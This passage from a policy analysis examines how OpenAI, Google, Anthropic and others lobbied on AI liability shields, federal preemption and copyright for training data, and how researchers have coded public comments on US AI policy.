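State legislators later adopted a more careful form of recognition. California's SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty through a federal rule if the state has designated that rule as equivalent or stricter. SB 315, Illinois's 2026 frontier safety law, also allows this for risk assessments and audits. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a developer that chooses a federal standard in Illinois counts as compliant only to the extent that it meets the standard, and failing to meet it also violates the Illinois law. This fixes the main flaw in OpenAI's proposal, because signing alone does not count as compliance. The state also decides which federal rules qualify. Morrison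 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency must list them on its website after consulting the attorney general.

### Google's rule on control and misuse

Google's March 2025 submission dealt with liability more directly than OpenAI's. Google proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's lifecycle should bear the responsibility and any liability for that step. For example, if a hospital adapts a general model to sort emergency patients and never checks its advice, the hospital would be responsible for the result. The developer would have to give the hospital documentation on how the model was trained and how people could oversee it.

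This is sensible when the developer cannot see what its customer is doing. But Google added that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", which does not follow from the rule about control. A chatbot's developer decides which requests the chatbot refuses. If its filters are so poor that anyone can get help with a weapon, a user who does so has misused the chatbot, but the developer has also failed at a step it controlled.

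Google offered no safety plan or testing in return for this protection, and set no minimum level of harm. The passage concerned only duties that a government chose to impose, so Google may not have meant to change ordinary injury law. In *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Meyer (2025) interpreted the passage as a condition, reporting that Google could accept federal rules for particular applications if those rules did not hold developers responsible for misuse.

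### What SB 3444 would have done

The clearest liability shield that a frontier developer supported was an Illinois bill, SB 3444, filed in February 2026 by State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's formal title, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if the case meets all of these conditions:

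- **Scale of harm.** At least 100 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage reaches $1 billion.
- **Type of harm.** The model caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either somebody created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.
- **Model.** Training took more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in computing power.
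- **Fault.** The developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- **Documents.** The developer had published a safety and security protocol, had followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release.

The protocol would need to include only a "high-level summary" of topics such as tests, risk thresholds and protection against theft. The developer would have to say whether it used outside testers, but would not have to use any. The bill set no minimum level of safety and required the developer to follow the protocol only before release. A company that promised to monitor its model for attacks but stopped after release would not lose the shield for that reason alone.

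Developers would not need the documents for a model that they did not expect to differ materially, in capabilities or risk, from one they had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to the EU's safety requirements or gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Lehane had proposed almost the same two options to Newsom, but here they would help a company avoid lawsuits as well as state paperwork.

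This clause was carelessly drafted. It deemed the developer to have complied with the whole subsection, including the condition about recklessness. A court would probably apply it only to the documents, but its literal wording might have protected a reckless company that had signed a federal agreement.

Because the shield applied only above a threshold of harm, a developer whose carelessness contributed to 99 deaths could face lawsuits from all 99 families, but after one more death it might face none. The shield would also cover $2 billion of damage that a model did on its own, but not the same damage done by hackers using the model, because people directed the attack. California had moved in the opposite direction with AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. A letter from the University of San Diego (2025) supported AB 316 on the grounds that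 victims would otherwise have no recourse, since an AI has no insurance or bank account.

Most of the injury lawsuits that developers faced would have continued. In May 2026, for instance, the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT had allegedly given the shooter. That case involved neither 100 victims nor any of the listed weapons.

### OpenAI's support, and its retreat

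OpenAI testified for the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supports "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Quartz, 2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a notable change for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

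Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who ran the company's relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, whose contents later became SB 315.

Two law professors whom Munis interviewed were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company that does something highly dangerous is typically liable regardless of its state of mind. The standard example is blasting with explosives, where the company pays for any damage however careful it was. SB 3444 would instead have required proof of recklessness, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get almost total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

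OpenAI reversed itself in May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbor. In her written testimony, published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help coordinate state and national standards, and had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people took as an endorsement.

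This explanation is hard to accept. Developers had to publish a protocol and a transparency report only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield there would be almost nothing left in the bill to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. A more charitable possibility is that OpenAI cared mostly about the clause on European and federal commitments, which it had been requesting since August, and accepted the rest too easily.

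The bill stalled in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists three deadline extensions and then, on May 22, a return to the Senate's Assignments Committee, but no vote. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315.

In June, OpenAI wrote in its federal blueprint that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". This contradicts the spirit of SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and which removed accountability for severe harms in particular. It doesn't formally contradict that support, because a shield with conditions is arguably not a blanket one. A limit on damages for companies that pass an audit would also be compatible with the June wording.

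OpenAI's texts are consistent on recognition across jurisdictions, but its position on liability has changed. From August 2025 onward, it asked for companies to be able to reuse one government's process in another's, and in its June blueprint it still wanted audits that would work across jurisdictions. On lawsuits, it went from asking for unspecified "liability protections" to supporting a bill with a near-total shield, and then to opposing that shield, within 14 months. It had also become less defensive about state law by August 2026, when it was asking California for stricter rules, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

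### Preemption as the price of federal duties

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each linked federal duties to preemption of state law, but on very different terms. OpenAI wanted Congress to displace state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a federal framework was in place. Mowshowitz read this as OpenAI accepting testing, audits and reporting in exchange for a single set of rules. It was a better offer than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, which sought similar relief in exchange for voluntary tests.

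Anthropic proposed stricter conditions for preemption. It said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal law at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, preemption should cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. Anthropic would also preserve lawsuits under state statutes and common law (judge-made rules on matters such as negligence). Complying with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption that it was not liable. The developer could presumably still tell a jury that it had complied, and the jury could decide how much weight to give that.

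The point about common law matters because preemption can end lawsuits without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst in his artery. The Supreme Court blocked the claims because a clause in federal law displaced state "requirements" for federally approved devices, and the Court counted injury law among them. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court considered the law on drugs, which had no such clause, and let a patient sue a drug company even though federal regulators had approved the drug's label.

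OpenAI's blueprint does not specify whether preemption would apply to negligence claims. Its sentence on accountability suggests that preemption would not, but a court would have to interpret whatever Congress wrote. Congress could settle the question with one sentence like Anthropic's. Khan called liability the hardest part of the blueprint to pin down. In her view, the threat of liability gives OpenAI's other proposed duties consequences, but the company stated liability only as a principle.

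Companies seeking preemption also faced pressure to make larger concessions. Representative Jay Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that this deal became untenable once Illinois legislators had approved mandatory audits, because safety advocates would lose more by accepting it. Companies that wanted to concede little would have done better to make a deal earlier.

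### A nerve agent attack with 300 victims

Suppose a man with some chemistry training uses a chatbot to help make a nerve agent and kills 300 people with it at a railway station in Illinois. The developer had published and followed a safety plan that met every legal requirement. But the plan called for testing the chatbot's filters only in English. The attacker wrote in another language, in which the filters barely worked. Nobody at the company knew this, although a day of testing would have revealed it.

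If the developer had no special legal protection, the families could sue it for negligence. They would have to convince a jury that a reasonable developer would have tested other languages, and that the chatbot made a real difference to the attack. The developer would blame the attacker, argue that he could have found the same information elsewhere, and point out that it had complied with the law. The families might well lose, but they would get a hearing and access to the company's internal documents.

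| Rule | Could the families sue for carelessness? | What could the state do? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | No, they would have to prove recklessness or intent | Very little, since the bill sets no penalties |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Unclear, because "liability protections" has no definition | Nothing under its own frontier security rules |
| Lehane, August 2025 | Yes | Treat the developer as compliant |
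| Recognition under SB 315 | Yes under ordinary law, but not under the act itself | Seek penalties if the developer missed its chosen federal standard |
| Google, March 2025 | Probably not, because a user misused the model | Depends on the regulation |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Probably, unless preemption reaches negligence claims | Nothing under a displaced state safety law |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, with no presumption for either side | Use any powers that Congress had not displaced |

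Suppose an employee had tested the filters in the other language, found that they failed, and warned managers, who released the chatbot anyway. That looks like recklessness, which means ignoring a known, serious risk, so SB 3444 would no longer protect the developer. The company would have been legally safer if the employee had never run the test. Negligence law instead encourages testing, because it can also hold a company liable for failing to look for risks.

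### Arguments for limiting liability

Developers want to know in advance what the law expects of them. After a disaster, a jury could decide that the developer should have run a test that nobody had thought of at the time, and juries in different states could reach different conclusions. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked for federal policies that would provide "clarity and certainty".

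This is a good argument for telling developers clearly which tests they must run, but a weaker one for a liability shield, because a shield makes liability predictable mainly by removing it.

Insurance is a harder problem. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI disaster on this scale. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, a risk that is hard for insurers to spread. Without insurance, a smaller developer may be unable to risk releasing a strong model.

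Nuclear power was also hard to insure in the United States. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited reactor operators' liability, but operators must buy insurance and, since 1975, contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. More than $10 billion would be available to victims. Illinois's SB 3444 included a liability limit but no such fund. The difficulty of insuring AI is therefore a much better argument for a cap with guaranteed compensation than for the Illinois bill.

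Liability protection could also persuade companies to accept government testing, though the five developers with CAISI agreements signed them without it. The incentive might still matter for a company that refuses to cooperate, or if the tests become much more intrusive.

### Arguments against

The threat of paying damages gives a developer a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, such as testing filters in more languages. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" beyond the disclosures it requires. A liability shield that covers carelessness removes much of the financial reason to take that care.

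Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damages would exceed what a developer could pay. US agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so 100 deaths correspond to about $1 billion, matching the two thresholds in SB 3444. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer. Its value would fall sharply after a disaster, but it could probably still pay for one that killed several hundred people. A pandemic that killed a million would cost about $10 trillion by the same measure, far more than any developer could pay. Liability is therefore most useful for disasters between those extremes, and SB 3444 would have removed it for many of them. For the worst disasters, governments need rules that work before the harm occurs.

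Victims also need money whether or not anyone was at fault. A liability shield without a compensation fund leaves them with their own insurance, public aid and a claim against an attacker who is probably dead or in prison. Negligence lawsuits take years, and the families in the example might lose. A fund paid for by developers would help victims more quickly and could exist alongside lawsuits.

### Evidence that could settle the question

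A state could test the argument about insurability fairly cheaply by asking several insurers to quote prices for $1 billion and $10 billion of cover, with and without an annual audit. If they offered cover for a small fraction of a large developer's revenue, the case for a liability shield would be weak. If they refused to offer it at any price, a cap with a public or shared fund would make more sense.

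Deterrence is harder to measure. Comparing states would not help much, because developers usually release the same model in all of them. Internal records would be more informative, since they could show whether a company added tests or delayed a release because its lawyers feared a claim. Researchers could also compare how thoroughly developers test for harms that have led to lawsuits, such as self-harm by children, with how thoroughly they test for harms that have not. A sharp increase in testing soon after the first lawsuits would suggest that liability deters developers, although bad publicity could have the same effect.

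## Copyright and access to training data

The costliest lawsuits that AI developers faced in 2025 were about copyright. Training a language model means copying huge numbers of books, articles and web pages, and developers mostly did this without asking the owners. Several companies therefore included requests about copyright when the White House asked for ideas on its AI Action Plan. They reasoned that models need data as much as they need chips and electricity, and that a court could cut off their access to it. They also stood to lose a lot of money as defendants, so it is hard to tell how much of their concern was for the country.

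*Fair use* is a rule in American law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to approve a *transformative* use, one that serves a new purpose. Because judges decide case by case, a developer cannot be certain that its copying is fair use until a court rules on it.

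A *text-and-data-mining exception* is a clause in a statute that lets people copy works so that a computer can analyze them. The EU's exception applies to commercial training unless the owner opts out. Britain's covers only non-commercial purposes and works the user can lawfully access, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### What the companies asked Washington for

In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from works and do not replace them, so training is fair use. It asked the government to oppose foreign copyright rules that would bind American companies, track how much data those companies could obtain, release more government data, and weigh in on lawsuits that threatened "pro-innovation principles".

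These proposals did not require a new copyright statute. OpenAI listed the lack of a US law clearly protecting training as one of China's advantages, but it did not ask Congress to pass one. Asking might have implied that existing law did not already allow training, contrary to what OpenAI was arguing in court.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* reported that Google also defended fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, partly because they spare developers lengthy negotiations with data owners. Meta, which went furthest, wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, according to Platformer. Such an order could have changed which side the Justice Department supported, but judges would still have decided what the Copyright Act means.

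PYMNTS' summary of the replies lists no copyright request from Microsoft or Anthropic. MediaPost's *Microsoft* reports that Microsoft instead asked for data from the federal government, which its president, Brad Smith, called one of the largest untapped sources.

However, Microsoft and Anthropic both belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that also included OpenAI, Google and Meta. The coalition asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use and to reject *statutory licensing*, in which the law grants permission and an official body usually sets the price. So the two companies' silence in their own letters is weak evidence that they were neutral.

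AI Progress also wanted to prohibit governments from forcing companies to disclose or provide access to datasets, algorithms and source code. Four months later, Anthropic proposed mandatory disclosure of safety tests. A company can publish its test results and keep its training data secret without contradiction, but the coalition's wording covered much more than training data. Read literally, it would also have stopped a government safety inspector from demanding to see a developer's code.

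### Two answers to the British government

Britain's consultation, which closed in February 2025, produced more detailed proposals because the government was considering changing the law. It offered four options: leave the law alone, require licenses in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception with an opt-out, which the government preferred.

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) supported the broad exception, which would not let copyright owners opt out. Developers would have to obtain their copies lawfully, use them only for training, and take reasonable steps to prevent infringing outputs. OpenAI feared that if opting out were easy, most copyrighted data would become unavailable and only the richest companies could buy enough of it. It counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer, though the same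 reply mentioned its $500 billion data-center project.

Google (2025) accepted that website owners could opt out using *robots.txt*, a file that lists pages automated visitors should not access, but wanted an additional exception for commercial research. It insisted that "training on the open web must be free", and that the right to opt out did not entitle website owners to payment.

Google could probably accept opt-outs more easily than OpenAI could. It cited an Oxford study in which half of news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler and nearly a quarter blocked Google's, so OpenAI would have lost access to more sites if the law had made those blocks binding.

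Suppose a novelist puts three chapters on her website and opts the site out of AI crawling. A fan then posts the whole novel on a public forum without her permission.

| Rule | Could a developer train on her three chapters? | Could it train on the fan's copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses in all cases | Only with her permission | Only with her permission |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, despite her opt-out | Only if the copy counts as lawfully obtained |
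| Google's proposal | No, unless the research exception applies | Unclear, since her opt-out does not cover the forum |

A copy of a novel posted on a forum is a serious problem for any opt-out attached to a website. A marker inside the file could travel with the novel. OpenAI supported such markers, according to Maher's (2025) *‘Unsustainable status quo’: AI companies and publishers respond to Govt copyright consultation*, but its preferred copyright exception would let developers legally ignore them.

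Authors would also need to know that their books had been used, but Google and OpenAI both resisted detailed disclosure of training data. Google said that ownership records are too poor for developers to document the copyright status of everything they use. OpenAI warned that more transparency would intensify demands for mass licensing. That is probably true, and it gives authors a good reason to want disclosure.

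### The national-security case for broad training rights

This argument is strongest when it is about losing access to data rather than paying for it. OpenAI expected Chinese developers to use copyrighted works whatever American courts decided. If American developers needed permission for each of billions of works, many with unknown owners, they would have to leave most of them out. Their models would get worse while Chinese models would not. American authors would gain little, because foreign developers would still train on their books and people would still use the resulting models.

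In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, a submission to the White House, law professor Sag (2025) adds that training could move abroad. Singapore and Japan already have laws that favor it. Sag wants the government to be ready to act if American courts rule against fair use. Foundation for American Innovation's *Comment on Request for Information* (2025) warns that losing the copyright lawsuits would damage the country's military as well as its economy.

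This is a strong argument against requiring individual permission for every web page, but a weaker one for making all training free. Congress could allow training and require developers to pay into a common fund. AI Progress called statutory licensing unworkable because someone would have to divide royalties among billions of works, including anonymous and unclaimed ones. An accurate division would be hard, but a rough one might still be fairer than paying nothing.

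The military part of the argument also has a narrower solution. Federal law already lets the government authorize a contractor to use a copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can then claim compensation from the government. This could protect a model built for the Pentagon without Congress having to settle the rules for every commercial chatbot.

### What authors, publishers and record companies replied

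The News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents American news publishers, asked the White House in March 2025 to respect intellectual property and support voluntary licensing. In October, the group argued that strong copyright gives the United States an advantage over countries with weaker protection, and that voluntary licensing was already working.

A licensing market existed. OpenAI had agreements with news organizations, and Google paid for some specialized material. In late 2025, Universal Music and Warner Music settled lawsuits against AI music companies and agreed to license recordings to them. But many of the deals covered things a developer could not take from the web, such as private archives or the right to display current articles in a chatbot. The deals show that developers will pay for access and cooperation, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could license the whole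 public web.

Google's reason for not paying was that no single work has unique value in training. This is nearly true, so an author who bargains alone has almost no power. But a developer would have no model if it lost every work, so a group representing millions of works could have a great deal of power. Google's argument therefore supports collective licensing fairly well, although Google opposed such licensing as too complex.

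British journalists and publishers mostly rejected the opt-out. According to Maher, the National Union of Journalists wanted developers to ask permission first, and magazine publishers wanted a regulator that could halt unlawful practices. Two parliamentary committee chairs pointed out that AI companies also benefit from copyright, since OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using ChatGPT's outputs to train a rival model.

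Unlike some other authors' groups, Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for writers who want to share their work widely, emphasized the importance of fair use for access to training data.

### What happened in court

While the companies were asking governments for help, American judges were reaching different conclusions.

- **Thomson Reuters v. Ross, February 2025.** Ross had copied legal summaries to train a search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters. The judge ruled that this was not fair use, and Ross appealed. The tool did not generate text, so the case is an imperfect precedent for chatbots.
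- **Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025.** Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.
- **Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025.** Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal.

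Alsup and Chhabria disagreed most about *market dilution*, the idea that a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it copies none of their sentences. Chhabria considered this potentially decisive, while Alsup compared the argument to complaining that schools teach children to write. Kent and Horton (2025) explain in *Whose Rules Rule?* that the judges also differed on piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate violation, whereas Chhabria considered the source of the books relevant but not decisive.

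Both judges rejected an argument that publishers favor, that developers harm authors by not paying for training licenses. That argument is circular, because a developer owes a license fee only if training without a license is unlawful. The US Copyright Office took a different view in a May 2025 report, which said that lost fees could count as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. If higher courts agree with the office, each licensing deal a developer signs could slightly weaken its fair use defense.

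The Anthropic settlement shows why the companies worried about damages as well as principles. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, so 500,000 books could in theory have cost $75 billion. The settlement equaled about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, but it covered only past copying of a limited set of books. At the same price per work, 100 million works would cost $300 billion.

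By mid-2025, developers had won some support for the right to train but were losing over their use of pirated copies. The law was still unsettled a year later. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* described American courts as divided, and Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026) counted dozens of pending lawsuits. In one, independent musicians were suing Google, which replied that they had given permission by uploading their videos to YouTube.

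European rulings were mixed too. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this infringed copyright. This finding is hard to reconcile with Google's statement to the British government that models contain no copies of the content they train on.

### What governments did

The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, did not give the companies what they wanted because it did not mention fair use. A commentary from Georgetown Law called the omission a "surprising snub" to the industry. The International Center for Law and Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* suggests that it may reflect the limits of presidential power. When Trump launched the plan, however, he said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book.

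The administration held another consultation that fall. Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*, reported that groups on both sides wanted to leave the question of AI fair use to the courts. The Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by large technology companies, asked Trump to order the government to oppose large class actions and heavy damages in AI copyright cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

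In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House took the view that training on copyrighted material is lawful, as Mondaq's *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains, but left the decision to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider making it easier for copyright owners to negotiate licenses collectively, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Trump's copyright deal* (2026). Publishers might need such a law because competitors who set a price together risk violating antitrust rules. The AI companies got the statement of support they had requested but no legal protection, and collective licensing could cost them money.

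The British government abandoned its plan for a new copyright exception the same month. Complete Music Update summarized the replacement policy as not being sure what to do. Google kept lobbying, and its British policy chief, Katie O'Donovan, argued that companies had to go abroad to train models. Some evidence for this came from Getty Images, which had dropped part of its British lawsuit against Stability AI, an image-model developer, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The music industry answered that moving abroad would not help if other countries also required permission.

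### Google's demands in 2026

Google's June 2026 blueprint still calls for free training on copyrighted work. It compares training to an art student walking through a gallery, and says the law should focus on whether a particular output copies an existing work. It says developers should offer opt-outs but does not propose requiring them by law. It also endorses new ways of sharing value with publishers, without promising any particular payment.

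In *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property*, Walker (August 2026) asked for a broad right to "train and ground", with a machine-readable right to opt out. *Grounding* means looking up sources, such as current web pages, to make an answer more accurate. Grounding may matter more to a newspaper than training does, because a reader who gets today's news from a chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper's site.

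Publishers have also worried that refusing to supply content to an AI product could make them harder to find in Google's search results. Britain's competition regulator can set special rules for Google's search business, which gives it some power over this. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the regulator imposed a new conduct requirement, and that in June Google began testing a control over how websites appear in its AI search features. Google planned to test the control in Britain first and then offer it worldwide.

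## What systematic studies of company submissions found

Several groups of researchers have classified or counted what companies and others told the government, because reading company proposals one at a time can lead people to quote the most striking passages and miss what is typical. The researchers mostly agree that companies want lighter rules than advocacy groups do. They found little sign that companies use written comments to overwhelm regulators with information, but companies also influence policy in other ways.

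Three of the five main studies use written comments. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, classifies the replies to the White House's request for ideas on its AI Action Plan. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared organizations' replies to the same request with the finished plan. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the sources cited in comments on federal notices about AI. In the other two studies, Leach analyzed testimony to the Senate, and Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024 about how the industry influences policy (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*).

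| Study | Material | Method | Who classified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvão and colleagues | 10,068 replies on the Action Plan, 45 of them read closely | Sorted submitters into three groups and six worldviews | An AI model, with a few manual corrections |
| IAPP | About 755 replies from organizations | Compared common requests with the plan | Not explained |
| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 comments on 40 federal notices | Extracted and counted citations | AI models, checked against human annotations |
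| Leach | 15 hours of testimony at six Senate hearings, 2023–2024 | Looked for recurring ideas | One researcher |
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | Recorded which channels of influence experts considered important | Two researchers, with two others settling disagreements |

### How researchers code a passage

In a content analysis, researchers define categories and rules for applying them, assign each passage or document to a category, and count how many fall into each. Other people can check the work, but the results depend heavily on the categories.

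Anthropic's March 2025 submission contains a good test sentence. If there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, the company wrote, then "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". Two careful coders could classify this quite differently:

| Question | One coder | Another coder |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would the rule bind? | Every developer of advanced models | Only the few largest, because of "like Anthropic" |
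| How strictly? | It is mandatory, because of "required" | It is conditional, because nothing applies until someone finds evidence of a critical risk |
| Who would benefit? | The public, through safer models | Anthropic, because it already tests and some rivals would have more new work |

Both readings of the rule's strictness are defensible. Carvão and colleagues describe Anthropic as advocating mandatory evaluations, but they also quote the sentence with its condition. A third coder might object that a duty to test isn't strict unless failing the test has consequences. Researchers could resolve these disagreements by adding categories for conditional duties and for the consequences of failure. Disagreements about who benefits are harder to resolve, because the coder has to predict effects that the sentence doesn't mention. None of the five studies coded all three questions.

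Coders also have to decide how much text to read at once. Google wrote that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. The preceding sentence, which the IAPP also quoted, concerns foreign regulation, so a coder who read the whole paragraph might classify the statement as trade policy, while one who read only that statement might classify it as opposition to licensing in the United States.

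Researchers often measure how well coders agree with a statistic called *kappa*, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Tran and colleagues had four people mark the citations in six comments and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. Kappa was 0.71 for where each citation was and 1.00 for what kind it was. These are good scores, but identifying citations is much easier than judging who benefits from a law.

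Carvão and colleagues instead reported simple agreement between two AI models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed on the type of submitter about 99% of the time and on worldviews about 85% of the time. The 99% is less impressive than it looks because 97% of the comments in the final dataset fell into one group. If the comments used for the comparison had the same mix, the models would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.8, which is still decent. However, two models can agree and both be wrong, especially if they follow the same flawed instruction. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) later warned that commercial models' assessments of AI policy vary with the prompt and the model, and that every scoring scheme builds in value judgments.

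### Whether companies and civil society want different things

Carvão and colleagues kept 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The AI model then gave each comment up to two of six labels, such as Accelerationist, for people who want fast development and few rules, or Safety Advocate, for people who mainly want to prevent catastrophes.

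Companies mostly wanted American leadership, more infrastructure and light regulation, and many asked for federal preemption of state laws. They rarely mentioned discrimination. Advocacy groups and academics put more emphasis on accountability, bias audits and redress for people harmed by AI.

The paper describes OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, and Microsoft, IBM and Intel as "Responsible AI Advocates". Anthropic was the main exception to the industry's lack of interest in safety rules. Venture capital firms were more hostile to regulation than the large companies were. One, True Ventures, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".

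Some of these labels are rather flattering because they reflect what a company emphasizes, which can differ from the legal requirements it would accept. IBM, for example, counts as a Responsible AI Advocate although it wanted voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory outside audits.

The "civil society" group is also very broad. It includes every private individual, companies outside the technology sector such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, and all trade associations, even those that represent technology companies. Johnson & Johnson, in this group, and the software company ServiceNow, in Small Tech, both wanted voluntary standards. Individuals affect the totals most, because only about 755 of all the replies came from organizations, by the IAPP's count. The paper's findings about advocacy groups, universities and think tanks therefore rest largely on 11 submissions chosen for close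 reading. The contrast with industry is probably real, but the 9,318 comments are weak evidence for it.

The model's instructions also influenced the results. The model had to label a comment National Security Hawk if it emphasized American leadership in international competition. According to NITRD, the federal research office that collected the replies, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". People who answered the question were therefore likely to get that label, whatever else they believed.

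The IAPP described the organizations as split between those that wanted faster innovation and those that wanted more federal guardrails, but found that even some organizations close to the administration saw a need for guardrails. The plan included popular requests on AI education, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business, but omitted others for copyright guidance, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses. The IAPP used words like "countless" and "numerous" instead of giving totals, and it did not publish its coding rules, so nobody can repeat the analysis.

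*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) applied topic modeling to the same consultation, using software to find groups of words that tend to appear together. Researchers don't have to choose the categories in advance with this method, but they still have to interpret them. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on their lives, while other groups were more concerned with how AI would develop. The authors concluded that the Action Plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns.

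The clearest divide may be between individuals and organizations of all kinds. The IAPP reported that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright infringement. When the White House published the comments, it described topics ranging from chip manufacturing to scientific research and did not mention copyright.

However, many such comments come from organized campaigns. Tran and colleagues reproduce two almost identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from a small business owner with clients in entertainment. Both attack "special carve outs in copyright law" that OpenAI and Google had requested. A campaign shows that many people cared enough to send a letter, but its letters all repeat the same argument.

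*Lost in Translation* (2025) compared AI consultations in three countries and attributed much of the variation in the mix of respondents to outreach and consultation design. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the replies and firms 24%, so a simple count would give companies far more weight there than in the American consultation, though neither count can replace an opinion poll.

### Who supplies evidence

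Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments. They removed form letters, extra attachments and anything shorter than two pages, which eliminated most comments from individuals. They then used an AI model to extract citations from the remaining comments. In a test against citations that people had marked, the model found between 81% and 90% of each kind.

Longer comments naturally cite more sources, so the authors used a regression to compare commenters at equal length. Their result is roughly:

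expected citations ≈ 4.0 × g × (L / L₀)^1.26

Here L is the comment's word count, L₀ is the typical word count, and g depends on who wrote it.

| Commenter | g | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

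Doubling a comment's length multiplies the expected number of citations by about 2.4 (2^1.26). A typical business would therefore have to write about twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did, and businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence the industry supplies.

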